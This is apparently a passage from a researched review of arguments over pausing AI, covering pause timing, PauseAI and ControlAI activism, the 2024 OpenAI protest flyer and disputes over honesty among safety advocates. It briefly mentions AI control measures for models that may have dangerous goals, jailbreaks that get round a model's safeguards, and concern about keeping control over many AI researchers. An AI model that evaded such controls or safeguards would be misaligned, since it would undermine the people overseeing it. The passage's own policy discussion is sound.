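When another forum user cited Shulman against a pause, Elmore said that Shulman had recently messaged her to clarify that he meant unilateral pauses, which PauseAI does not advocate. The user quoted the interview at length and concluded that Shulman might support a universal pause but would prefer it later. The interview partly supports both readings. Shulman treated a binding agreement among the great powers as a separate case, as Elmore said, and his point about losing influence to less careful companies applies only if some of them continue. But his argument that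 time is worth more later applies to any pause, and his ideal agreement would start close to the automation of AI research. He didn't say whether he would want a global agreement to start earlier if one were available.

### What automated AI research has changed

By late 2026 AI was writing most of the leading companies' code and doing a growing share of their research. OpenAI and Anthropic had both published statements that summer about AI doing AI research and the possible need for a coordinated slowdown. So the stage Shulman wanted to save a pause for had begun to arrive. No one has refuted his premises, but they now give much less reason to wait.

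Two of Belrose's premises are less convincing now. A pause in 2026 would leave safety researchers with models far stronger than GPT-4. One LessWrong commenter conceded that a pause in 2023 might have been too early to be useful, but thought this unlikely to be true of one in 2026. The overhang argument contrasts the jump after a pause with gradual progress without one, but if AI speeds up its own development, progress may be sudden either way. The displacement argument has weakened less, since it depends on how rivals behave.

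Some people want to delay a pause until AI reaches human level, when it could help more with safety research. Dickens (2026), in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP*, argued that this would make a pause harder to achieve. Human-level AI would be worth so much money that companies would fight any halt. AI good enough to speed up safety work would probably speed up capabilities work even more, because developers can measure capabilities more easily. And if one person with a strong model could do the work of a research team, inspectors would struggle to catch secret projects. Dickens acknowledged that mass unemployment might create enough public anger to outweigh these obstacles.

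Katja Grace had just published a short case for pausing as soon as possible, and Dickens was adding to it. Grace argued that governments can't stop an industry at a moment's notice, and that managing one pause would make the next easier. Commenters disputed the second point, citing COVID-19, when emergency measures taught officials a lot but also created lasting opposition. One thought an early pause had about even odds of making a later one more likely. The US government's move to control new models that summer had made another commenter more confident that it could act quickly.

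It can be hard to tell when the conditions for a pause have been met, as Karnofsky has described. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the revision that removed the RSP's implied commitment to pause unilaterally. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger safeguards because it could no longer make a good case that a model's risk was low. More than nine months later, after considerable work, including a large randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single line that a model would clearly cross. A government deciding when to begin a conditional pause would face the same uncertainty.

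Karnofsky also reported great pressure to conclude that models were below the danger levels, since the opposite finding could have forced Anthropic to stop. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes the same incentive. It says the company made the change mainly because it feared that less responsible developers would take the lead if it slowed down, which is the displacement argument from 2023. Karnofsky said that RSPs had never been meant to bring about a substantial voluntary pause. Critics in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* thought this was hard to reconcile with his earlier writing on commitments to stop under set conditions. Rejecting a promise to stop unilaterally does not contradict his 2023 preference for a global pause.

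People have changed their minds in both directions. In March 2026, the commenter who had expected a treaty to cut the risk by only a sixth added a note saying they no longer held that view, but gave no new figure. *Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios* (2026) describes a pause advocate who became more wary after talking with a contributor to the research group Anima Labs, just as a series of security incidents had made a slowdown look likely.

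Some newer proposals for slowing AI would still let it advance very fast. One is "Plan A", a proposed agreement between the United States and China, discussed in an 80,000 Hours interview (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). Under the plan, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. A supporter of Plan A could agree with Elmore that the world needs a treaty and still reject her demand for an indefinite halt.

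## The worry that protest alienates companies and policymakers

In March 2025 a computer science student asked LessWrong readers why so many people in AI safety seemed to favour a slowdown while so few publicly backed PauseAI. The student thought these people should either support the group or show they had a better plan. Some respondents rejected the policy itself. Others objected to the campaigning, which they thought would waste influence, close off opportunities or make them look foolish.

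One respondent doubted that anyone could build a better-liked version of PauseAI, because any group that takes action has to choose its demands, priorities and tone, and each choice will put off some people who would like a pause. The user 1a3orn thought the situation was typical of political movements, in which radicals think moderates are cowardly, moderates think radicals are careless and ask for the impossible, and each side reads the other's arguments in that light. If either view is right, PauseAI could be short of support without having done anything unusually badly.

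### Political capital and access

Several respondents thought of influence as limited. One said that AI safety had very little political capital and that a pause wasn't going to happen, so asking for one would only let people ignore advocates' other opinions. They preferred to press the companies to adopt control measures, safeguards meant to work even if a model has dangerous goals. Another warned against demands that get people "thrown out of the room". A third thought that someone who asks for a pause and is refused can't then ask for anything else.

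A commenter who was glad that PauseAI existed raised the related worry that opponents can quote a person's support for a pause, even if that person would settle for much less, and present it as a wish to destroy America's technological lead. Most AI safety groups had instead asked US lawmakers for basic reporting and transparency, which is harder to attack. But the commenter's own example weakens the point, since SB-1047, the failed California bill, did not call for a pause and the commenter recalled that its opponents had lied about it anyway. Someone else replied that a field known for a single modest request had failed to widen the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians consider respectable.

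Elmore and PauseAI US want to ask early to widen that window, but on the political capital view, each refusal makes the next request harder. Both effects are plausible, and which is stronger probably depends on who is asking, because an adviser who relies on a minister's patience has more to lose than a protester the minister has never met.

People had told Grace by 2022 that access to the companies raises the same problem. The anonymous company researcher in the 2023 debate also objected to public campaigns for a pause. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* (2025) credits the insider approach with transparency rules in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, parts of the EU's AI Act, and more computing power for alignment research inside the companies. But the Trump administration rescinded the order, and by late 2025 the EU was preparing to weaken and delay its law.

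Activists also argue that access is worth little if people keep it by staying quiet. Connor Leahy and Gabe had discussed pauses with investors, politicians and safety people. They kept hearing people say that stopping AI would be great but was infeasible, and that endorsing it would damage their credibility, so they would avoid outright lies but be tactical about what they said. Leahy and Gabe criticised this reasoning. If every adviser follows it, a politician may never learn that most of them would prefer a stop, and will have one more reason to think a stop is infeasible.

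ControlAI tested part of this worry in Britain. Its organisers say policy experts had warned them that politicians would not listen to talk of extinction or superintelligence. In just over a year they briefed more than 150 lawmakers, and 112 backed a statement calling for binding regulation of the most powerful AI. A critic on LessWrong counted only 35 of the 650 members of the House of Commons among the signatories, looked up five at random and found that one had given a speech about superintelligence. Talking frankly about extinction evidently did not stop ControlAI from getting meetings with lawmakers, though it is less clear that many of them changed their priorities. ControlAI also holds no demonstrations, so its experience is poor evidence about protest.

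PauseAI holds protests, and politicians still meet with it. Da Rui and Fournes report that eight members of the European Parliament attended its Brussels conference in February 2026 and that its German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag. Saskia Bricmont, one of the European members, agreed with PauseAI's position but asked for more public support, because she saw too little public pressure as the obstacle. However, politicians who accept PauseAI's invitations are the ones whom protest is least likely to have put off.

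Da Rui and Fournes also describe a case in which public pressure on a company did not reduce the government's access to its models. PauseAI's British chapter published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed by 60 policymakers. Press coverage of the letter revealed that the company had not let the British government's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months after the letter, Google gave the institute early access to Gemini 3 Pro, though the letter may not have been the reason.

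### Association and status

Some critics fear that outsiders will judge everyone in AI safety by the protesters. *What are some criticisms of PauseAI?* (Eevee, 2024) invited objections on the EA Forum. Marcus Abramovitch replied that PauseAI's "juvenile stunts" made EA and AI safety advocates look less serious, and that its protesters called the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic evil. When asked for evidence, Abramovitch linked to a video of a protest. Another user pointed out that nobody from PauseAI says this in the video, in which the crowd chants that OpenAI "sucks" and that Hassabis is "reckless". Abramovitch conceded that he might be misremembering but thought the general point stood. Ben West found the chant about Hassabis fairly tame for a protest.

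In the same thread, Matrice Jacobine accused PauseAI of copying the climate movement without the scientific consensus behind it. Jacobine argued that protesters who blocked an AI company's office to warn of extinction would look like caricatures of doomsayers, as Extinction Rebellion protesters would have in the mid-nineteenth century. Greg Colbourn thought the late 1980s were a better comparison, since the climate scientist James Hansen testified to the US Senate in 1988. Elmore asked how critics thought a consensus comes about, and said that acting as if an issue matters is a large part of it.

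Concern about status also affects people who agree with the protesters. One LessWrong respondent who supported PauseAI US felt silly each time they defended it publicly. They explained that protests feel low-status, while machine learning research and long policy reports feel high-status. People seldom admit to being influenced by status, so this concern may be more common than the thread suggests.

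Da Rui and Fournes explain the caution with an example from finance, where Fournes used to work. A fund manager who loses money when everyone else does can blame the market and keep the clients, but one who loses money alone goes broke. Similarly, a politician who worries about AI before colleagues do takes a bigger personal risk than one who joins later. If so, the risk of association is highest for the first respectable supporters and falls as others join them.

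A member of CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, said that perhaps the most important criticism of PauseAI was its low reputation. The Future of Life Institute's statement on superintelligence had attracted far more support than a similar one from PauseAI, although CeSIA's polling suggested that people wanted a slowdown. Fournes replied that the CeSIA member was confusing reputation with reach, pointing out that the institute spent $17 million in 2024 and PauseAI had spent under $600,000 in three years.

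But Fournes also said that people like Yoshua Bengio, one of the most eminent AI researchers, deliberately keep some distance from PauseAI's advocacy to protect a middle-ground position. Fournes's account came without any statement from Bengio, and someone like Bengio might also stay away because they disagree with PauseAI's demands. Still, Fournes heads PauseAI and has no obvious reason to invent a reputational risk in supporting it.

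### Starting a race, or winning the wrong rules

Tamsin Leake, who favours a pause, was about 50:50 on whether campaigning for one does more good than harm. Leake feared that warning governments would inspire them to try to build AI first, as Bostrom's early warnings had inspired some listeners to do. Leake did not regret those warnings, because they also created the field of alignment research, but thought governments had far more power to do harm.

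A reader answered that the companies already had enough money and talent to end the world, and that governments entering the race might even slow it by dividing the researchers and chips. Leake replied that attention to AI could still rise, and that a treaty would probably gain only a few years. The objection is weaker now, because by June 2026 China was reportedly preparing a $295 billion plan for data centres and would hardly have needed protesters to alert it to the value of AI.

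Mikhail Samin's 2023 post *AI pause/governance advocacy might be net-negative* also mentions the danger of a race, and warns that intelligence agencies will hear claims about AI's abilities "ten times louder" than claims about its dangers. But Samin was more concerned about winning regulation for the wrong reasons. If campaigners persuade politicians to act on AI-assisted bioweapons and on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards, the companies could spend heavily, solve both problems and carry on training larger models. The campaigners would then have to tell the politicians that the real danger was always something else. By then officials may feel deceived, the existing rules would be hard to change, and the companies would no longer be on the campaigners' side.

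Samin recommended explaining extinction risk openly from the start, so the argument applies more to advocates who hide their main concern than to a group that campaigns openly about extinction. Samin did criticise some activists for careless claims. One advocacy group's web page had said that bad actors would probably use AI to hack everything and shut down the internet, a claim Samin thought a cybersecurity expert would dismiss. The group made changes after Samin contacted it.

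One commenter preferred imperfect rules, because they would at least establish that AI is an unsafe industry in need of oversight. In the commenter's example, which used invented numbers, there is an 80% chance that AI becomes superhuman gradually, and modest regulation has a 50% chance of preventing disaster in that case and none otherwise. Modest regulation would then succeed 40% of the time, compared with 5% for a more ambitious strategy that worked equally well regardless of how fast AI advanced. Samin answered that a few extra months would not be enough to solve alignment, so the dispute is partly about how hard alignment is. Samin has since added a note saying that the post no longer fully represents Samin's views.

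### Whether to build a mass movement

By 2025 some activists wanted to turn AI safety into a popular cause. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, made the fullest case against this in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* (2025). Leicht argued that experts keep revising their view of which AI policies would help, and that a popular movement can't change its demands as quickly. A movement built around pausing at the level of GPT-4 would already be out of date. Nobody can observe the risk of extinction going down, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits.

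Leicht therefore expected such a movement to drift towards causes with wider appeal, such as jobs, the environment and dislike of technology companies. Politicians could then satisfy it with rules that did nothing to prevent catastrophe. Experts who had spent years building credibility would also share the blame for the protesters' worst actions.

Leicht also thought that organising public concern could make it look paid for. In the summer of 2025, 99 US senators voted to strike down a proposed federal ban on state AI laws. He believed the opposition had persuaded them because it looked spontaneous. If AI safety funders had been building a movement on the populist right beforehand, supporters of the ban could have traced the angry phone calls back to those funders.

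One reply is that radicals often help moderates. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, gave Transformer the example of Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The public disliked the tactic, but Social Change Lab concluded from its research that it drew attention to home insulation and helped more moderate groups win policy changes. Rogers added that radicals can also tarnish a whole movement, particularly through violence. Leicht accepts that radicals can help, but only when the public sees moderates as clearly separate from them, which he thinks is unlikely if the same funders pay for both.

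PauseAI has struggled to separate itself even from PauseAI US. A commenter warned da Rui and Fournes that the public would judge the two organisations together, despite any disclaimers, unless one of them changed its name. Da Rui and Fournes share some of Leicht's caution. They want to distance PauseAI from general anti-AI sentiment, refuse to ally with groups they expect to foster violence, and can withdraw the PauseAI name from a chapter that strays. Fournes also argues that a single precise demand makes a movement harder to capture. Leicht would answer that a precise demand becomes outdated. However, a treaty to halt development until experts know how to make AI safe should last longer than a numerical limit on training.

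Alex McCoy, who runs left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, opposed Leicht more directly in an April 2026 article in Transformer. McCoy called Leicht's view typical of the "anti-politics" of the AI safety community. He argued that Congress will pass laws about AI regardless, and that the organised groups that take part will shape them. Because the AI safety community can't match the industry's money, he argued, it needs allies who can bring voters. McCoy thinks that people who march about jobs, surveillance or their children are protesting against effects of the same problem, which is that a few unaccountable billionaires are gathering enormous power. Leicht acknowledged a huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else, and said he had no solution.

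Some of the evidence supports both men's arguments. In March 2026 Social Change Lab ran a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different harms from AI. According to *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, extinction did least to make them willing to act, scoring 14 out of 100. That supports McCoy's view that other issues will draw the large protests. It also gives organisers a reason to talk about extinction less, which is what Leicht fears. *AI populism's warning shots* (2026) describes a public that sees AI as something billionaires are forcing on it and doesn't much care whether the technology is useful. People with that view might welcome a pause without caring about the conditions for ending it.

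PauseAI's march in London in February 2026, which it organised with groups that work on present-day harms, suggests that the loss of focus is a real risk. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who came because of those harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at an assembly afterwards. A participant who supports PauseAI disputed this, saying that the organisers had agreed on the demand before the march and that each table at the assembly only listed its concerns. The participant also complained that PauseAI's speaker had not mentioned existential risk. A PauseAI organiser in Australia estimated that about half of the people who join there are much less interested in extinction than in other grievances, though volunteers try to bring conversations with politicians and journalists back to extinction.

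A broad coalition could also become a partisan one. One reader told Transformer that a purely left-wing movement would not persuade a right-wing administration. Leicht instead proposed narrow groups that speak for particular people, such as artists or workers. He pointed to Encode as a model, a youth organisation that made progress on AI law by campaigning against child sexual abuse material. McCoy also wants to work with people who have their own reasons to act. The two disagree mainly about whether to unite those people in one movement with AI safety in its name.

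### Evidence that alienation has happened

Most of the case rests on prediction. Leicht conceded in a footnote that the harm he feared had not occurred in the fight over state AI laws, but only, he said, because PauseAI's part in it was tiny compared with the campaign led by Steve Bannon, the former Trump adviser. The outcome is therefore weak evidence either way. David T, a critic on the EA Forum, predicted that protest could provoke the richer and better connected side into lobbying harder. The industry's lobbying did grow, and by April 2026 the pro-AI political network Leading the Future claimed to have raised $140 million. But the network opposes regulation in general, and its existence doesn't show that protesters provoked it.

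Insiders have also offered anecdotes that outsiders can't check. Samin reported that contacts in Washington had confirmed that several feared harms "actually happened", but described them only with placeholders in square brackets. The harms came from approaching policymakers without enough experience or coordination, whether or not anyone mentioned extinction, so they may have had nothing to do with protest. In Eevee's thread, one commenter compared PauseAI's lobbyists to amateurs who join a professional football team and make it look bad. When another user answered that none of the professionals was trying to score, someone replied that this was "completely false" but that they couldn't say more. Leicht wrote that senior US officials watch where AI safety money goes and readily dismiss advice linked to the main funders. That would be a serious problem, but it would exist even without protests.

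A few cases are public. *The past and future of AI safety*, an attack on the field, describes a richly funded movement that "has pushed to pause AI research" and immediately turns to the Center for AI Safety, whose statement on extinction risk did not call for a pause. Moderates fear this kind of guilt by association, although a hostile writer might well have attacked the centre anyway. The centre has also cut ties with a campaigner, John Sherman, to protect its name. It parted with him about two weeks after hiring him as director of public engagement, when clips emerged of his inflammatory remarks about AI labs.

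The clearest case of alienation involves an ally. In 2026 a commenter called davekasten told da Rui and Fournes that Elmore's personal attacks on X had made it hard to work with either pause group, and linked to posts in which Elmore had criticised davekasten for attending a conference where Anthropic employees were present. davekasten would not donate to PauseAI US while Elmore worked there, or to PauseAI while it shared the name, but had still told some people that PauseAI US suited their values. Another reader liked many of Elmore's posts and thought it was probably useful to have someone confront people about cooperating with AI companies. The dispute concerned one leader's posts about people in AI safety and had little to do with demonstrations.

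None of these critics named a company that had shut out safety researchers, or an official who had dropped a proposal, because of a protest. Such cases would be hard to document, since people rarely announce that they have stopped listening. There are also few cases to compare because, according to *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* (2026), almost no major AI safety organisation has tried activism or coalition-building.

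In November 2024 Michael Dickens planned to donate to PauseAI but worried that the evidence for protest was thin and that some peaceful protests might backfire. Seven months later, after reading all the high-quality studies of other movements he could find, he wrote in Eevee's thread that he was now more confident that peaceful protests work, and that PauseAI's tactics resembled those in the studies. But a march that wins over the public could still put off the company researchers and officials insiders depend on.

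## Disputes over honesty and claims about the companies

Activists and insiders have also accused each other of misleading people. Critics say the activists make slanted claims about AI companies, while activists say some people privately want AI stopped but won't say so in public. The two sides often agree on what was said but disagree about what readers would have concluded from it and whether anyone intended that conclusion.

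### The February 2024 protest at OpenAI

Elmore planned the 12 February 2024 protest at OpenAI about six weeks ahead, as a general call for a pause. Then, on 10 January, OpenAI deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy, and a week later TIME reported that the company would take the Pentagon as a client. Elmore's protests combine a permanent "big ask", pausing AI, with a "small ask" tied to the news. The small ask for this protest was that OpenAI end its relationship with the Pentagon and accept no military clients.

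Elmore wrote in the press release that OpenAI had changed its charter, when it had changed its usage policy. The charter sets out the company's mission to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity. The usage policy only covers what customers may do with its public services, so changing it is much less serious. Elmore had quoted the charter in an early draft and slipped into using the word for both documents, and her proofreaders missed the mistake. She said that repeating it aloud had half convinced her that OpenAI had broken with its guiding document. When she noticed, she spent hours tracking down copies, marked the corrections with an asterisk and told the protesters' group chat, but she kept the demand about the Pentagon.

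Mikhail Samin attended the protest and sent Elmore a critical draft the same night. He cared less about the word "charter" than about what the corrected text still left out. It did not mention that OpenAI had announced it was working with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on open-source cybersecurity tools and was discussing how to prevent suicide among veterans. It also left out that OpenAI still prohibited customers from using its services to develop weapons or hurt people. Samin added that the old policy could not have stopped OpenAI from signing a separate contract for weapons work, because it covered only the public services.

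Samin judged an omission like this by whether people would be more willing to attend once they knew the details. One of his housemates became less willing. Three or four pro-Palestinian activists attended to oppose military uses of AI that might be helping Israel, and Samin thought they might not have come if they had known what the work was. This evidence comes from one critic and concerns only a handful of people, but a commenter called Jason reached a similar conclusion by imagining a reader who knew almost nothing about AI safety. Jason thought such a reader would assume the work was military in the ordinary sense, feel misled on learning the truth, and stop listening to the group. This objection applied whether the flyer referred to a charter or a usage policy.

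A commenter who helps to run LessWrong raised a different objection, arguing that terms of use mostly bind customers, so a company that relaxes them hasn't broken a promise. LessWrong's own terms, for example, limit automated requests, but the site has often made exceptions. The corrected publicity still accused OpenAI of revising its "ethical and safety boundaries". The commenter also disliked the idea of counting anyone who came to a protest about pausing AI as a supporter in an unrelated controversy about the military.

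Elmore admitted to Jason that she and her proofreaders had been too immersed in the subject to realise people would think of weapons. She told the LessWrong commenter that the text had rested on an accusation of hypocrisy, which she would have removed if she had been thinking clearly and not rushing to fix the one word. But she stood by the demand itself, because she thought that starting to work with militaries was worth opposing and that cybersecurity work could lead to work on weapons. Someone could agree with her about that and still think the flyer should have mentioned the cybersecurity.

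Much of the argument was about the word "deceptive" in the original title of Samin's post. A reader asked him to use "misleading" instead, because deception implies intent. Samin changed the title and explained that he had meant the community as a whole, though he couldn't rule out that Elmore had known how people would read the text. At the end of January he had warned her in a message that people without the context might think OpenAI was helping the Pentagon with offensives. Elmore replied that she had found his criticisms confusing and had taken him to be arguing mainly that cybersecurity work was harmless. After rereading their messages, Samin said he was no longer certain it had been a misunderstanding, and he offered to let a third party read the exchange. His summary still calls the messaging deceptive. It is clear from the messages he quoted that Elmore received a warning, but not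 how she understood it.

### Whether activists should answer to the community

Samin wanted the EA community to design "mechanisms" that would stop a single organiser from publishing misleading claims. He suggested stronger norms about acting unilaterally, so that others could look into a plan and advise against it. He did not want to check everyone's publicity himself.

Elmore replied that PauseAI US is not an EA organisation and neither needs nor seeks EA approval. She wrote that her being an effective altruist did not commit the organisation to EA norms. She accepted that she had not met her own standard of accuracy, and planned to have her first employee check all communications.

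An employee who knows the campaign well would probably catch a wrong word like "charter". A missing fact is harder to catch, and Elmore's proofreaders missed this one because they already knew the story. An outside reader is more likely to notice, and PauseAI US could ask for such a reader without accepting that EA has any authority over it. But Samin was in a sense an outside reader, and his warning did not get through to an organiser who was handling the press almost alone.

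In the same post, Elmore accused effective altruists of a "courage problem". She said she saw fear in people's eyes when they considered opposing AI companies or losing the legitimacy of associating with them. A former OpenAI employee agreed that the companies had made it uncool to say that racing ahead might well kill everyone, and that peer pressure and money affect even people who think they are immune. A technical researcher said policy professionals in the field were terrified of mentioning extinction or a pause, but invited insiders to correct this impression.

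Critics have also made factual mistakes about activists. Abramovitch said PauseAI's protesters had called executives "evil", then corrected the word to "reckless" but still claimed to be "at the very least directionally correct". Someone could defend the Pentagon flyer in the same way, since OpenAI was going to work with the Pentagon.

### The charge that insiders hide their support for stopping

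Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour had earlier made a harsher version of Elmore's complaint about courage. In *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy* (2023), they argued that the tactical silence they kept encountering among people in AI safety was a form of lying. Leahy ran the AI company Conjecture, and Alfour signed the EA Forum copy as "Gabe".

Leahy and Alfour argued that many people in AI safety believe a saner world would already have stopped all progress towards AGI, but in public talk much more about responsible scaling policies. In their account, politicians and investors therefore conclude that most of the community accepts further scaling and that anyone who calls for a stop is on the fringe, and the companies then use this against the activists. Their example was Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had presented a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position.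 They called keeping quiet about the belief "lying for personal gain", the gain being influence, and wrote that Paul Christiano's silence was the most conspicuous. They said people could prove them wrong by stating publicly that a saner world would stop.

The argument depends mostly on its first step, and the evidence for that step was private conversations that nobody else could check. Christiano replied under the post that he didn't think he had ever hidden his views. He often said that building AI later and more slowly would reduce the risk, and usually added that this would be costly and would need clearer evidence of danger. He also linked to his new post on RSPs, which he had written because several people had asked where he stood. In it, he preferred a good enough global pause to even very good RSPs, which is close to what Leahy and Alfour were demanding.

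Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher on friendly terms with many of the people under attack, doubted that they held the belief in question. Many of them thought that policies short of a pause could bring the risk below the 10% that Leahy and Alfour had mentioned. Many also thought that a pause on scaling alone would have little value, and that a pause covering chips would be very valuable but extremely hard to achieve. Someone with those views can't explain them to a politician in one simple sentence.

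Christiano's organisation, ARC, had described RSPs as a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Joe Collman, another commenter, objected that the phrase suggested a moratorium wasn't worth discussing, although ARC had made no argument against one. Greenblatt conceded that ARC should have said the question was open. He also thought that organisations, especially AI companies, should state clearly what they believe about the risk and what policy they would ideally want.

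Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, came closest to taking up the challenge by putting in writing what Leahy and Alfour said people were hiding. He wrote that if he had a magic button that would stop all AGI progress for 50 years, he would "absolutely press that button". But he saw little point in getting everyone to say so, because he did not think the generic pause that Leahy and Alfour wanted him to promote would be good policy. He argued that a magic button that halved consumption would probably solve climate change, yet pressing climate scientists to endorse shrinking the economy had hurt their cause. Eli Tyre noted that Hubinger had already praised pause advocacy in the first sentence of an earlier post.

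Readers of Leahy and Gabe's EA Forum crosspost made a similar point with the minimum wage. A person who wants $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15 because it's more achievable, provided they don't conceal their preference for $20. Another reader asked whether most people at Open Philanthropy or on the companies' safety teams really believed the sentence they were being told to publish. If they didn't, Leahy and Gabe's standard would treat ordinary disagreement as secret dishonesty. *lukeprog's quick takes* is an example of such disagreement. The forum user lukeprog is more agnostic about whether superintelligence would kill everyone, but still wants people who are sure of it to argue "loudly and repeatedly", because political will is what's missing.

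### Omission, evasion and lying

Some people who disliked the accusation thought it contained some truth. Tyre had recently interviewed people in AI policy while evaluating grants. He believed many of them worried most about AI taking over, but talked to officials about AI-designed bioweapons because that sounded less strange. He did not call this lying, since they believed in both dangers, but he thought it would become lying if an official asked directly about a takeover and they understated the risk. Still, he feared that almost everyone in a position to give a serious warning might decide not to. He acknowledged that the people he was criticising knew far more about government than he did.

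Tyre also found that established advocates discouraged newcomers from speaking freely. In his example, some inexperienced effective altruists propose a licensing scheme to congressional staff and embarrass themselves. When professionals bring a similar proposal six months later, the staff already associate it with fools. He thought this danger was real but also that it pushed everyone towards saying the same cautious things.

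Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, gave an example from a Senate committee hearing that people could check. Senator Peters asked what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter in the near future. Jason Matheny, head of the research institute RAND, began with "I don't know" and then described rules that would be useful whether AGI was near or far. Habryka thought the answer did not reflect Matheny's real beliefs. Arthur Conmy replied that the senator's question had shifted towards timing, so Matheny might have meant that he was unsure about dates.

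Ben Pace then reviewed the recording more closely. The question had been about "apocalyptic" risks, and the two witnesses before Matheny had played them down. Pace concluded that Matheny had avoided the question, which Pace considered different from lying, and Conmy eventually mostly agreed. The case is good evidence that an influential adviser passed up a chance to warn senators, but weaker evidence that he misrepresented his beliefs, because his critics were inferring what those beliefs were.

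Eric Neyman, who worked with Christiano, objected to the accusation of bad faith more than to any particular claim. He argued that once people treat someone's words as calculated moves, they can't take anything that person says at face value, and discussion becomes impossible. Neyman had also seen reports of a truck circling Parliament Square in London for ControlAI. It showed a video of Christiano giving his estimate of the danger, with a slogan on the back attacking responsible scaling. It looked to Neyman like an attack on Christiano. Habryka thought the quotations were fair, but worried that passers-by would assume Christiano agreed with the campaign's view of responsible scaling policies.

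On 18 October 2023, ControlAI's website still did not name anyone behind the campaign. By the time of this argument, it listed Andrea Miotti, who also worked at Conjecture, as director. Daniel Filan defended anonymous political speech, which can protect people from unfair retaliation. Someone who had worked on the campaign said Conjecture staff other than Miotti had almost no influence over it, and praised Miotti's honesty.

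Alfour conceded in a follow-up, *On Lies and Liars*, that his first post had lacked nuance. He defined a lie as any communication that predictably makes people more wrong about the world or about the speaker's beliefs. By this definition, people can lie by accident, and honest people can lie constantly by repeating their group's stock answers. The corrected Pentagon flyer would probably also count as a lie, if Jason was right about how an ordinary reader would take it. Most people hear the word "lie" as an accusation about motives, which is what upset Elmore about "deceptive" and Neyman about "lying".

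In *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a dialogue with Habryka, Olivia J thought Leahy and Alfour had made good points about how people who don't state their beliefs make honesty harder for everyone else, but felt that the language of lying and cowardice was "off". Olivia J had once gone on a very similar rant, but became more sympathetic to people working with government after moving to Washington. According to a note added to the dialogue, the harm lies in what audiences end up believing, not in unethical intentions.

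### Disputes in 2026

The charge came up again in February 2026, when Alfour (2026) wrote in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community* that AI policy organisations had systematically avoided talking about extinction. In the comments, he gave the example of Britain's AI Security Institute, arguing that if its staff care mainly about extinction, it is bad that the institute's report on AI trends doesn't mention it.

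Habryka, in turn, said that ControlAI's earlier campaign against deepfakes (fake but realistic images, video or audio of real people) had exaggerated the problem with cherry-picked statistics, and guessed that ControlAI had run it in bad faith to slow AI down. Alfour denied that the campaign was misleading. He pointed to specific claims on its page, including that anyone can fake a person from one photo or ten seconds of speech, and said that the full case was in a separate report. He also asked how big a problem Habryka thought ControlAI had made deepfakes out to be. This is a fair question, because a charge of exaggeration should specify what an accurate campaign would have claimed. However, Alfour's essay lists deepfakes among the short campaigns that ControlAI ran early on "to get things going funding-wise".

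Later that year Miotti responded to an accusation that ControlAI's leaders had been "quite consistently deceptive" and had deliberately blurred existential risk with other issues. He listed eleven articles, speeches and testimonies from 2023 to 2026 in which he, Leahy or Alfour had warned of extinction, and asked for sources for the accusation. The list is good evidence against the claim that ControlAI hid its main concern, but it doesn't settle whether the deepfakes campaign was accurate.

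In June 2026 the activist groups PauseAI and ControlAI disagreed about whether a statement by Anthropic was a call for an AI pause. In the statement, a blog post published on 4 June, Anthropic wrote that AI might soon design its own successors. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company believed it would be good "to have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic was urging an industrywide pause. In PauseAI's *Anthropic calls for an AI pause over safety concerns*, Maxime Fournes said that the company "is now calling for a pause". ControlAI's *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* accused Anthropic of being deliberately vague to please both worried people and investors.

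ControlAI was right about the sentence, because wanting the option to pause is different from asking for a pause. PauseAI quoted the sentence near the top of an article, although the sentence contradicts the article's headline. Anthropic had also listed demanding conditions for any meaningful pause. Several leading companies in several countries would have to stop on the same terms, and each would have to be able to verify that the others had done so.

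ControlAI's evidence of deliberate vagueness was less sound. Part of it came from a CNN interview with the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. ControlAI wrote that Clark had sidestepped a question about losing control of AI, and quoted him as saying "We're going to keep building it" when the presenter asked about a slowdown. A reader of *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* on LessWrong supplied the rest of both answers. Clark had ended the first by asking how people could maintain control over huge numbers of AI scientists. In the second, he had added that he had a gas pedal but no brake pedal, and that the world might one day want to take its foot off the gas. ControlAI had also said that companies like Anthropic made no concrete commitments, but Clark's post included a promise to organise discussions on the subject and publish the results. The reader agreed that this was much weaker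 than a commitment to pause.

Another commenter thought that Anthropic's wording might reflect what its leaders sincerely believed. People who expect AI to turn out well with reasonable precautions can want the option to pause later and still think a pause now would be disastrous because it would delay AI's benefits. The commenter argued that refusing to take these people seriously until they endorse an immediate halt would lose the support of people who could help develop the means to pause.

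## Disputes over claims about the science of AI risk

Safety researchers have also disputed activists' claims about the danger itself. Most of these critics think advanced AI might well kill a great many people, but they object when campaigners present a serious possibility as a near-certainty or support their claims with figures that are weaker evidence than they seem.

### Whether everyone would die

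Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the strongest version of the claim in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. "It" means superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything. Yudkowsky and Soares both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which by then was campaigning for a halt.

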